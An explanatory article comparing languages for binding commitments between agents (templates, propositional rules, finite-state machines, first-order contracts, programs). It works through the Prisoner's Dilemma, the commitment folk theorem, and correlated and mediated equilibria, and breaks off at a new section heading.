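# How expressive should commitments between agents be? Templates, propositional rules, finite-state machines, first-order contracts and full programs compared

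## Games, binding promises and the languages they are written in

In game theory, a commitment is a plan of action that an agent makes binding on itself before play begins. Two firms that sign a contract make commitments, as does a shop that advertises that it will match any competitor's price. Commitments matter most where agents acting freely would end up with an outcome they all dislike. A binding promise can sometimes lead to a better outcome, especially if its terms depend on what the other agents do or promise. The form in which promises are written limits what an agent can promise. Economists, logicians and computer scientists have proposed forms ranging from fixed templates with a few blanks to arbitrary computer programs.

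### A game in which promises matter

A game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In a one-shot game the players choose once, all at the same time. The standard example of a game that goes wrong is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates (C) or defects (D). Let the payoffs be as follows, with player 1's payoff first in each pair:

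| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1: D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, illustrates the game with two programmers who each decide whether to open some of their disk space to public use. Both are better off if both open it than if neither does, but each would most like to keep their own space closed while the other's is open.

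If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore a strictly dominant action, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The same holds for player 2, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

Most games have no dominant actions, so game theorists usually analyze them with a weaker concept, the Nash equilibrium. This is a combination of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. A strategy may be a single action or a random choice among actions, in which case the payoffs are averages. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because any chance of cooperating lowers a player's average payoff.

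A player's security level is the lowest payoff the other players can force on it when it plays its best reply. Suppose player 2 cooperates with probability *p*. Player 1's best reply is to defect, which pays 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Player 2 can reduce this to 1 by setting *p* to 0. The same holds with the players swapped, so each player's security level is 1. This is the harshest punishment available, and no threat can make a player accept less, because it can always get at least 1 by defecting. A payoff that gives every player at least its security level is called individually rational. For example, (3, 3) is individually rational, but (0, 5) is not because player 1 gets less than 1.

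### What a commitment device must supply

Talking does not solve the dilemma. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) observes that the players already know everything about the game, and that each gains by defecting whatever the other announces. They lack a commitment device, which is anything that makes an agent's stated plan binding and lets the others know that it is binding.

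The binding can be hard or soft. A hard device removes actions, as when a general burns his boats so that his army cannot retreat. A soft device leaves every action open but attaches a penalty to some of them. In the game above, a fine for defecting must exceed 2 to be sure of working, because a player can gain at most 2 by defecting (5 instead of 3).

The second half of the definition, that the other players know about the commitment, is easier to overlook. An agent that binds itself in secret gives nobody else a reason to behave differently. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines a commitment as an enforcement, knowledge of which can change incentives. Strictly, the players need common knowledge, meaning that each knows the promise binds, knows that the other knows it, and so on. A player who doubts that the other knows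 about its promise cannot count on the response the promise was meant to produce.

Real devices supply both things imperfectly. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes, among other familiar defects, that legal contracts leave cases unspecified and are expensive to enforce, that reputation needs accurate monitoring and patient players, and that someone may alter a program after the other side has inspected it. Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways of assuring users that a digital commitment will hold. One is to prove cryptographically that the device did what it was supposed to do, and the other is to watch for violations and punish them. When they wrote, most working systems relied on the second because it was much cheaper, but it fails when the enormous gain from one violation outweighs the punishment. They mention incidents in which attackers exploited such an imbalance and caused a loss of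 $20 million.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four games of this general kind, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and found that the models defected throughout when no mechanism was added. Of the four kinds of remedy tested, the two that worked best were third parties to whom the models could delegate their choice and contracts that attached payments to actions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) expects agents that trade and negotiate to need escrow, assurance contracts (pledges that take effect only if enough others pledge) and smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and carry out their own terms. Smart contracts would serve software agents much as they serve people, and with the same limit, since their conditions must have a reliable digital record. They could not cover an agreement about the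 physical state of a building unless someone supplied such a record.

### Why "I will cooperate" is not enough

Suppose player 1 uses a perfect commitment device to bind itself to cooperate unconditionally. Player 2 then chooses between 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, and defects. Player 1 gets 0, less than the 1 it would have got without the device.

Giving the device to both players does not help either. If player 2 has bound itself to cooperate, player 1 gets 3 by doing the same and 5 by staying free to defect. The same is true for player 2, so a pair of unconditional promises is not an equilibrium. The fine has the same problem if each player decides separately whether to be liable for it.

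Unconditional commitments can be useful. For example, a large firm that adopts a technical standard early, and cannot easily go back, gives smaller firms a reason to follow. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a general version due to the economist Ludovic Renou, in which each player commits to a subset of its actions and the players then choose from those subsets. This improves outcomes in games where giving up a threat encourages the others to cooperate, but it does not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

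A conditional commitment is a binding plan whose action depends on what others do or have committed to. If player 1 binds itself to cooperate when player 2 cooperates and to defect otherwise, player 2 gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. As Dafoe and colleagues point out, one such commitment is enough for both to cooperate, provided that player 1's device can observe player 2's action before acting.

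That proviso is demanding in a one-shot game with simultaneous moves, and when both players make promises of this kind, the promises may not determine an outcome. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) works through the possibilities. If both players commit to match the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the promises, and the promises don't determine which one occurs. If one player commits to match and the other to mismatch, no outcome fits. Two retailers who each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50 have the same problem, since no pair of prices makes both advertisements true. *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2009) concludes that contracts that react to actions need an outsider to settle what happens, which defeats the purpose of letting the players contract among themselves.

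To avoid the circle, Kalai and colleagues propose letting each device respond to the other player's device instead of the other player's action. Their example is a divorce with the payoff structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse may hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. The lawyers know each other's types. With the payoffs above, two flexible lawyers bring their clients 3 each. A spouse who switches to a tough lawyer, or who comes without a lawyer and is aggressive, gets 1. One who comes without a lawyer and cooperates gets 0. Hiring flexible lawyers is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing representation. There is no circle because the choice of lawyers is settled before anyone acts.

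Either spouse may also choose not to use a lawyer, so commitment is voluntary. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any two-player game, a rich enough set of commitment devices can support every feasible, individually rational payoff.

### One promise in five languages

A commitment language is the set of conditional commitments that agents can write down and have enforced in a given setting. Its expressivity is how many different conditional plans agents can state in it. Its reach is the set of payoffs of the base game (the game without commitments) that can result from an equilibrium of the game with commitments. Reach does not depend only on the number of plans available. The flexible lawyer is a single conditional plan that brings (3, 3) within reach, while any number of unconditional promises would leave the players at (1, 1).

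Five kinds of language have attracted most of the work, and the promise "I cooperate if you do" looks different in each.

A *template* is a mechanism of fixed form in which only the parameters change from game to game. One example is a mediator, a third party that plays for the agents who delegate to it, by a rule announced in advance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rule is to play C for both players if both delegate, and D for the one who delegates if only one does. An agent makes this promise by delegating. Another template, the correlating signal, recommends an action to each player, who is free to ignore it. It cannot bind players to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who is told to cooperate still gains by defecting.

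*Propositional logic* builds conditions out of simple statements with "and", "or" and "not". Let *c*₂ stand for "player 2 cooperates". Player 1 can then promise to play C if *c*₂ and D otherwise. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) attaches conditions of this sort to actions as guards, in a somewhat richer language that can also refer to earlier and later rounds. With more players, "I vote yes if everybody does" is just as easy to write. But because these conditions refer to actions, if two players each promise to cooperate exactly when the other does, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection again fit the promises.

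A *finite-state machine* has a limited number of states, each with an action attached, and rules for moving between them based on the other player's last action. Because it reacts to past actions, it needs a repeated game. The promise becomes the strategy tit-for-tat, which takes two states, one for C and one for D. The machine starts in the C state, and after every round it moves to the state that matches the other player's last action. Strictly, this is the promise "I cooperate if you did last time", with unconditional cooperation in the first round.

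*First-order contracts* take their name from first-order logic, which adds variables and the expressions "for all" and "there is" to propositional logic. In the model of Peters and Szentes, every contract is a finite text with its own number (its Gödel code), and it turns the number of the other player's contract into an action. A player can then promise to play C if the other contract's number is the same as that of the player's own contract, and D otherwise. Peters and Szentes compare this to a state that exempts non-residents from income tax if their home state has a "reciprocal" agreement, meaning one that grants the exemption on the same terms. Showing that a contract can refer to its own number without an infinite regress takes some ingenuity.

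*Turing-complete programs* are written in languages that can express any computation a computer can carry out, including ones that never end. Each player submits a program that receives the other's text and produces an action. In Tennenholtz's formulation, the promise is to cooperate if the other program is the same as this one and to defect otherwise. Two copies of this program form a program equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, because a player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. Tennenholtz's language is far from Turing-complete. It has no loops, so every program in it halts, but it is enough to compare two texts. Turing-completeness matters only for programs that run or analyse their opponents.

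### Two axes, and no single ladder

The five languages differ in what a condition may refer to and in how much computation it may use.

| Language | What a condition may refer to | Computation it may use |
|---|---|---|
| Template (mediator) | Who has delegated | Looking up a fixed rule |
| Propositional rule | Actions in the same round | Evaluating one formula |
| Finite-state machine | Past actions, as far as the states record them | A fixed, finite memory |
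| First-order contract | The text of other contracts, through their numbers | Any function that arithmetic can define |
| Turing-complete program | The text of other programs, and their behaviour | Any computation, with no guarantee that it ends |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation depends almost entirely on the first axis. A program that compares two texts needs almost no computation, yet it secures cooperation because it can refer to the other player's promise. Zhu and colleagues object that devices of this type make agents reveal their strategies or their source code, which may be impractical.

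Computation matters when a condition depends on what the other program does, not just how it is written. Van der Hoek and colleagues recall J. V. Howard's 1988 observation that a program with a few added spaces no longer matches the original in a text comparison, although it behaves exactly the same. Testing whether the two programs behave alike would avoid this problem, but that question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm that always halts can answer it in every case.

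The languages in the table come from separate literatures and make different assumptions, so the table is not a ranking with programs at the top. A mediator requires a third party whom everyone trusts, and a finite-state machine requires repeated play. Even the last two rows are out of order in one respect. Arithmetic can define functions that no program computes, so a first-order contract can have terms that no machine could carry out.

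Some commitments do not fit the table. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language-model agents negotiate contracts in two forms, code that a program enforces and prose that a judge interprets when applying it. A prose contract can refer to anything the parties can describe, and what it commits them to depends on the judge's reading.

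## Setting the target: which outcomes conditional commitments can reach

Before designing a commitment, an agent has to decide which outcome it wants and check that some commitment could achieve it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the obvious target is mutual cooperation at (3, 3), but a player in a strong bargaining position might demand more than 3. The other might accept less than 3, because without a deal it would get only 1. For two players who know each other's payoffs, game theory gives an exact limit to such demands.

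### The region of possible agreements

A target has to meet two conditions. First, it must be feasible, meaning that some probability distribution over the game's outcomes yields it on average. Game theorists call such a distribution a correlated strategy because it can link the players' actions, which independent randomization cannot do. The feasible payoffs are the convex hull of the entries in the payoff table. In the running example, they fill the quadrilateral with corners (3, 3), (5, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 5).

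Second, it must be individually rational, which here means at least 1 for each player. This excludes the parts of the figure near (5, 0) and (0, 5). If the players mix (3, 3) with (5, 0) and give (5, 0) probability *q*, player 1 gets 3 + 2*q* on average and player 2 gets 3 − 3*q*. Player 2's payoff falls to 1 when *q* is 2/3, which gives player 1 4⅓. The same holds with the players swapped. The region that meets both conditions therefore has corners (1, 1), (4⅓, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4⅓), and neither player can expect more than 4⅓ from any agreement the other would accept.

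The folk theorem for repeated games concerns almost the same region. In the form used in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025), it holds if every feasible payoff strictly above the security levels can be an equilibrium payoff when the players are patient enough. Repetition lets players punish each other in later rounds. A game played once has no later rounds, so the punishment has to be built into the commitments.

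### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues model commitments with what they call a device space, which consists of a set of devices for each player and a response function *R* that assigns a pair of actions to every pair of devices. The players choose devices simultaneously, *R* determines their actions, and they receive the base game's payoffs for those actions. Choosing devices is therefore an ordinary game with its own Nash equilibria.

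Circular promises cannot arise in this model, because anyone who sets up a device space must specify the actions for every pair of devices in advance. For example, the two retailers who promised to undercut each other by $50 could each advertise a posted price and a rule that responds to the competitor's *posted* price. If both post $500, both sell at $450. Nigel Howard had earlier tried to keep conditions on actions by building an infinite hierarchy of plans, each responding to the opponent's plans one level down. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the hierarchy found few applications because of its complexity.

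They call a device space voluntary if it lets each player play the base game as if there were no devices. For every action, the player must have a neutral device that simply plays that action. Each of the opponent's devices must also respond identically to all of the player's neutral devices, so it can detect that the player has stayed out but not which action the player will take.

The second requirement protects the security level. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match. Player 2 can guarantee breaking even on average by tossing its coin. If player 1 had a device that could see player 2's choice and copy it, player 2 would lose every time, and might sign a very bad agreement to avoid that. In a voluntary space, a player who stays out faces an opponent whose behavior does not depend on the player's action. The player's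 best reply to that behavior gives it at least its security level, so no equilibrium can give it less.

By the theorem, every finite two-player game has a voluntary device space in which any individually rational correlated strategy, meaning one that gives each player at least that floor, yields the payoffs of some Nash equilibrium. The players may have to choose their devices at random in that equilibrium. The same device space works for every such strategy, so nobody has to build a new one for each agreement.

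### How the proof works

The proof constructs the space explicitly. A device has three parts:

1. a target *x*, which is either a correlated strategy or a blank that means "no deal";
2. a number *r* between 0 and 1;
3. a fallback action *s*.

The response function compares the two targets. If they are the same and not blank, it adds the two numbers and keeps only the part after the decimal point. It then divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per outcome, with lengths equal to the probabilities in *x*, and picks the outcome whose segment contains the result. If the targets differ or either is blank, both players play their fallback actions.

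In the equilibrium, both players name the same target. Each draws its number uniformly at random and its fallback from the mixed strategy that holds the other player to its security level. A player could deviate in two ways. If it chooses its number differently, the decimal part of the sum is still uniformly random because the other player's number is, so the odds stay the same. If it names another target or leaves the target blank, the other player uses its fallback, and the deviating player gets at most its security level. By assumption the target gives each player at least that much, so neither deviation helps.

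Dafoe and colleagues remark that a set of unilateral conditional commitments can be equivalent to a multilateral unconditional one. In this construction, for example, each player submits its device alone, but together the devices form a contract that takes effect only if both players have named the same terms.

### An uneven target

Suppose player 1 has the stronger position and the players settle on (4, 1.5). This is an even mixture of (3, 3) and (5, 0), so player 2 always cooperates while player 1 cooperates half the time. This outcome lies inside the region, since 1.5 is more than 1.

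In this case player 1 could produce the mixture by tossing a coin on its own. But player 1 gets 5 when the result lets it defect and only 3 when it does not, so it has an incentive to misreport the toss. The players need a jointly controlled lottery, a random choice whose odds neither of them can change alone. Kalai and colleagues describe a version with sealed envelopes for a custody dispute, which works equally well here. Each player puts the number 1 or 2 in an envelope. If the numbers match, the contract has both players cooperate, and if they differ, player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates.

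| | Player 2 writes 1 | Player 2 writes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 writes 1** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| **Player 1 writes 2** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

If player 2 chooses its number with equal odds, player 1 averages 4 from either number. If player 1 does the same, player 2 averages 1.5 from either number. Neither can shift the odds. Both players' fallback action is to defect, so refusing the contract would give player 1 at most 1 instead of 4, and player 2 at most 1 instead of 1.5.

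The envelopes must stay sealed until both players have submitted them. Kalai and colleagues suggest a cryptographic substitute in which each player openly submits a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Only the player who built the number can tell how many prime factors it has, and that player later proves the count by revealing the factors.

The lottery also needs fair randomness, which game theorists usually take for granted. *Jointly Controlled Lotteries with Biased Coins* (2018) studies what players can do without it. If player 2 could choose its number only with a coin known to give 1 seven times in ten, player 1 would always write 2 and get 5 in 70% of cases. Player 2's average payoff would fall to 0.9, so it would do better to stay out.

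Even with fair odds, the contract is individually rational only on average. Half the time player 2 ends up with 0, which is less than it could have got by defecting. The device must therefore bind the players even after they know the result of the lottery.

In some games the lottery is also necessary because players cannot get the same payoffs by randomizing separately. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two players who can each fight or relinquish. If both fight they get 2 each, if only one fights it gets 10 and the other gets 0, and if both relinquish they get nothing. A lottery that gives each player an equal chance of being the only one to fight yields 5 each on average. With separate coin tosses, sometimes both would fight and sometimes neither would. If each fights with probability *p*, each gets 10*p* − 8*p*² on average, which is never more than 3⅛.

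### What players can reach by giving up actions

The theorem depends on conditional commitments. Without them, players can still give up some of their actions in advance, as in the model in *Commitment games* (Renou 2009).

Ishii (2022), in *Commitment games revisited*, illustrates the model with a game that resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma but differs from it in one important respect:

| | Player 2: a | Player 2: b |
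|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: a** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: b** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Action b is dominant for player 1, so without commitments both play b and get 1. If player 1 first discards b, player 2's best reply is a, and both get 2. The commitment works because player 2 wants to do whatever player 1 does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, player 2 would defect even if player 1 had committed not to.

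Renou nevertheless shows that this kind of commitment can lead to efficient outcomes when the players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma a fixed number of times. A strategy for a repeated game already specifies how to respond to the other player's earlier moves, so a player who discards some of these strategies is in effect making a conditional commitment.

Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006), in *Bilateral Commitment*, analyze two-player games in which an action is a point on a scale, such as a tax rate, and each player can restrict itself to an interval. They find that in every outcome the players can support this way, at least one of them is playing its best reply in the original game. If neither were, either could commit to an action slightly closer to its best reply, and the other would not react. They also prove that in games with smooth payoffs such outcomes are almost never efficient, except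 at the ends of the scale. A player at its best reply loses almost nothing by moving a little in the direction that helps the other, so some other pair of actions would usually make both better off. In their example, two countries compete for capital by cutting taxes. Treaties that limit each country to a range of rates can make both better off than having no treaty, but none of these treaties is efficient.

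In their setting, extra rounds of commitment make no difference, but they can matter in games with a finite number of actions. Ishii constructs a game with five actions per player whose only Nash equilibrium has payoffs of (1, 1). One round of commitment raises the payoffs to (2, 2), or to (5, 3) if the players choose their commitments at random. With four rounds, the players can reach (9, 10).

Letting players promise each other money is not a reliable substitute either. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) starts from Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie's result that when players simultaneously commit to payments that depend on the outcome, even a game that already has an efficient equilibrium can end up with inefficient ones. This happens because each player uses its promises to change the game in its own favor. A mediator who cannot bind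 anyone, and controls only the order of moves and what each player learns, also falls short of a folk theorem. Salcedo (2012), in *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments*, explains that such a mediator can deter only the player who moves first.

### How much expressivity full reach requires

The devices in the proof are very simple. They compare two targets, add two numbers and look up an outcome, without analyzing the opponent's reasoning. Whoever sets up the space needs to know the available actions but not the payoffs, as Kalai, Kalai and colleagues point out in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007), an earlier version of their paper.

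Kalai and colleagues prove that, if the payoffs are rational numbers, a finite set of these devices can cover the whole region exactly only when the region is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. The Prisoner's Dilemma region is not such a rectangle, so covering it exactly takes infinitely many devices. If the players accept probabilities in whole percentages, about 35 million devices per player are enough, each consisting of four percentages, a number from 1 to 100 and a fallback action. To reach only (4, 1.5), four devices are enough: sign and write 1, sign and write 2, stay out and cooperate, and stay out and defect.

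More powerful devices do not necessarily let players reach more outcomes. Tennenholtz's programs can output a random choice of action, which Kalai and colleagues' devices cannot, yet his theorem covers only the payoffs that players can get by randomizing separately. This is because he considers equilibria in which each player submits one definite program, whereas Kalai and colleagues let players choose their devices at random.

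Extra expressive power can even do harm. In another of their examples, a copier can hold a trend setter to a payoff of 2, but only by choosing between two styles at random. If the language also included a device that could read the copier's fallback action, the trend setter could use it to pick the opposite style and be sure of 3. The copier's threat would then no longer enforce any agreement that paid the trend setter less than 3, and the copier would need another device that punishes opponents for reading its fallback. Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving devices that read fallback actions out of the language.

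For two players with complete information, a small, carefully chosen language can therefore reach every outcome that any voluntary commitment could. A designer needs some other reason to use a more expressive language, for example that the parties cannot be expected to submit identical terms.

### Selection, more players and private information

The theorem shows that (3, 3), (4, 1.5) and every other point in the region can be an equilibrium, but it gives the players no way to choose among them. *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) describes the same gap as a weakness of the folk theorem for repeated games. Players do badly when their commitments name different outcomes. If player 1 submits a device that names (4, 1.5) and player 2 submits one that names (3, 3), both fall back on defection and each gets 1.

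Kalai and colleagues expect that ordinary conversation would usually solve this, as it does when a buyer and a seller agree on which of an estate agent's many contracts to sign. They also suggest a default target, such as the outcome with the largest total payoff, which would be (3, 3) here. A default makes coordination easier, but whoever sets it largely decides how the players share the gains.

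With more than two players, the security level depends on how well the punishers can coordinate. Suppose one player hides on the left or the right, two others each search one side, and the hider loses 4 only if both search the side where the hider is. If the searchers toss separate coins, they both pick that side a quarter of the time, so the hider loses 1 on average. If they can secretly agree on a side, they find the hider half the time, and the average loss is 2. Kalai and colleagues state that their method extends to any number of players if the punishers can coordinate in this way, which they can do through a jointly controlled lottery of their own.

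The treatment of failed agreements also matters more in larger groups. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) lets players condition on each other's actions and gives everyone the worst payoff in the game if their promises do not single out an outcome. This works well with two players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each has only four plans (always cooperate, always defect, match and mismatch), and these are enough for mutual cooperation. With four or more players, every combination of actions becomes an equilibrium, however bad it is for some of them, because the others can write their promises so that any change by one player leads to disagreement. A player who commits to nothing suffers the same penalty, whereas a voluntary device space would protect that player.

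Finally, the theorem assumes that both players know all the payoffs. For private information, Kalai and colleagues give only an example, in which two people search for a treasure and each knows only whether it is at their own home. By choosing between a stubborn and a flexible device, they signal what they know, and their chance of meeting at the right place rises from 2/3 to 1.

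## Using a template: correlated, coarse correlated and mediated equilibrium

Agents who have settled on a target may need only a template to state it, not a rich language. Game theorists have already worked out what the common templates can achieve, so the designer mostly has to solve some inequalities. The templates differ in how much they bind the players. A correlating signal does not bind them at all. A coarse correlated equilibrium binds them more, because players promise to follow the advice before they hear it. A mediator binds them most, because it can punish players who do not delegate to it.

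### Advice that players may ignore

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can either yield or dare the other to yield. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, uses these payoffs:

| | Player 2: yield | Player 2: dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Player 1: dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver dares and gets 7 while the other yields and gets 2. In the third, each driver yields with probability 2/3 and gets 4⅔ on average.

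Now suppose a device picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both yield, only player 1 dares, or only player 2 dares. It tells each player only that player's part. A player who hears "dare" knows the other heard "yield", and gets 7 by daring instead of 6 by yielding. A player who hears "yield" knows only that the other is equally likely to have heard "yield" or "dare". That player gets 4 on average by yielding and 3½ by daring. Both players therefore follow the device's signal, and each gets 5 on average, more than in the mixed equilibrium.

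This is a correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over outcomes from which no player can gain by departing from its own advice while the others follow theirs. Let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that the device recommends *a* to player 1 and *b* to player 2. For every action *a* that player 1 might hear and every alternative *a*′, the distribution must satisfy

Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *p*(*a*, *b*) [*u*₁(*a*, *b*) − *u*₁(*a*′, *b*)] ≥ 0,

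where *u*₁ is player 1's payoff. The bracket is what player 1 loses by switching from *a* to *a*′, and the sum weights each loss by the probability of the advice that goes with it. Player 2 has the matching condition.

The unknown probabilities enter these conditions only as multiples and sums. The search for the best correlated equilibrium is therefore a linear program, which standard algorithms solve quickly. In Chicken, let *y* be the probability that both yield, *d*₁ and *d*₂ the probabilities that only player 1 or only player 2 dares, and *z* the probability that both dare. To get the largest total payoff, the designer maximizes 12*y* + 9*d*₁ + 9*d*₂ subject to four conditions:

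- player 1 obeys "yield" if 2*d*₂ ≥ *y*;
- player 1 obeys "dare" if *d*₁ ≥ 2*z*;
- player 2 obeys "yield" if 2*d*₁ ≥ *y*;
- player 2 obeys "dare" if *d*₂ ≥ 2*z*.

The probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1. A crash is worth nothing, so *z* should be 0. Adding the two conditions for "yield" gives *d*₁ + *d*₂ ≥ *y*, so *y* can be at most ½. The best device has both players yield half the time and each player dare alone a quarter of the time, which gives each an average payoff of 5¼.

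Signals can also make larger problems easier. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies a leader who commits to a strategy and to payments before several followers respond. Finding the leader's best commitment is NP-hard if the followers play the Nash equilibrium that suits the leader best, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. But if the leader can also send the followers signals, linear programming finds the best commitment efficiently for any number of players.

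People follow such advice less reliably than the theory assumes. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, report an experiment in which people playing Chicken followed about 75% of the recommendations that came from a correlated equilibrium and 53% of those that did not. The players could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but a designer should allow for frequent disobedience.

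Aumann also shows that players in a one-shot game who don't bind themselves can reach only a correlated equilibrium, whatever private information they have. This assumes that they start from the same probabilities for everything that might happen, and that it is common knowledge that each maximizes its expected payoff. Both drivers would like to yield every time and get 6 each, but that outcome is not a correlated equilibrium, because a driver who is sure that the other will yield prefers to dare. They need some kind of commitment to reach it.

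### Promising to obey before hearing the advice

The smallest such commitment is a promise to follow the device's advice, made before the player knows what the advice will be. The economists Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial proposed this in 1978, and the result is now called a coarse correlated equilibrium. Forges and Ray explain it with one of Moulin and Vial's games:

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: middle | Player 2: right |
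|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1: middle** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Top is always better than bottom for player 1, and left is always better than middle for player 2. Without bottom and middle, left is also better than right, and top is the best reply to left. The only correlated equilibrium is therefore (top, left), where each player gets 3.

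Consider a device that picks each of the three diagonal outcomes with probability 1/3. If both players obey, each gets 4 on average. This fails if the players can disobey after hearing the device's advice. When player 1 hears "bottom", it knows that player 2 heard "right", so it can get 4 from top instead of 2. But suppose player 1 must decide whether to commit to obeying before it hears anything. If it doesn't commit, it must choose an action without knowing what player 2 will do, and it gets an average of 8/3 from top, 8/3 from middle or 1 from bottom. Committing gives it 4, so it commits, and the same reasoning holds for player 2. Both players would also commit to a device that splits its draws evenly between (7, 2) and (2, 7), which gives each of them 4½ on average.

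In general, a distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if, for every fixed action *a*′ that player 1 might play on its own,

Σ<sub>*a*, *b*</sub> *p*(*a*, *b*) *u*₁(*a*, *b*) ≥ Σ<sub>*a*, *b*</sub> *p*(*a*, *b*) *u*₁(*a*′, *b*),

and likewise for player 2. These conditions are linear as well. They are weaker than those for correlated equilibrium because they compare only averages over all the advice a player might hear.

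The extra commitment is therefore to follow advice that will sometimes be unwelcome. It includes no threat, because if player 1 stays out, player 2 still plays whatever the device draws for it, with the same probabilities as before. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) accordingly uses coarse correlated equilibrium to model delegation to an intermediary that cannot punish anyone for refusing.

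Forges and Ray cite duopoly and public-good games in which this promise helps substantially, although plain advice adds nothing to Nash equilibrium. But the promise makes no difference when every player has only two actions. In Chicken, a driver who refuses the device and always dares acts differently from its advice only when that advice would have been "yield", so refusing the device has the same effect as accepting it and disobeying "yield". The best the two drivers can get therefore remains 5¼ each.

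In the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither template helps, because defection is dominant. For player 1, the condition for obeying "cooperate" is −2*p*(C, C) − *p*(C, D) ≥ 0, which holds only if both probabilities are zero. Player 2's condition rules out (D, C) in the same way, leaving only mutual defection. Promising obedience in advance does not change this, because a player can stay out and defect without changing the other player's action, even if the device has drawn "cooperate" for that player. Kalai and colleagues note that a player who has received a signal can no longer affect what the others do, whereas a player who changes its conditional commitment may change their actions too.

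### Delegating to a mediator

A mediator does respond. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2006, and Tennenholtz explains in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (2008) that such a mediator cannot force anyone to delegate, and that an agent that stays out can take any action. The mediator has power only because agents can rely on it to follow the rule.

Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues formally define mediated equilibrium in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*. For every group of players who might delegate, the mediator specifies a probability distribution over the actions it will play for them. Each player then either chooses an action or delegates. If it is a Nash equilibrium for everybody to delegate, the result is a mediated equilibrium. The players need not tell the mediator anything except that they are delegating. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*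 (2023) cites Monderer and Tennenholtz's proof that letting players send richer messages to the mediator adds no equilibria.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator already described plays C if both players delegate and D for a lone delegator. The players then face this game:

| | Player 2: delegate | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: delegate** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1: C** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
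| **Player 1: D** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 delegates, player 1 gets 3 by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating on its own. If player 2 cooperates on its own, player 1 gets 5 by either delegating or defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by either delegating or defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than any other choice, and it is strictly better when the other player delegates too. Mutual defection remains a Nash equilibrium, since delegating against a defector gives a player the same 1 as defecting.

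The payoffs are those of the flexible lawyers in the divorce example, but one agent now acts for both sides. The template has two blanks: the agent's action when both players delegate and its action when only one does. If the designer wrote C in both blanks, a player could stay out, defect and get 5 instead of 3. If the designer wrote D in the first, delegating could get the players nothing better than mutual defection.

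*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) simulates a marketplace in which the agents fill in the template's blanks themselves. Each agent proposes what a mediator should do with a trade if both parties delegate to it, and what it should do if only one does. The agents then vote, approving as many designs as they like, and the winning design applies for the session. The agents are told that canceling the trade when only one party delegates prevents exploitation but may discourage agents from using the mediator.

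### What punishment puts within reach

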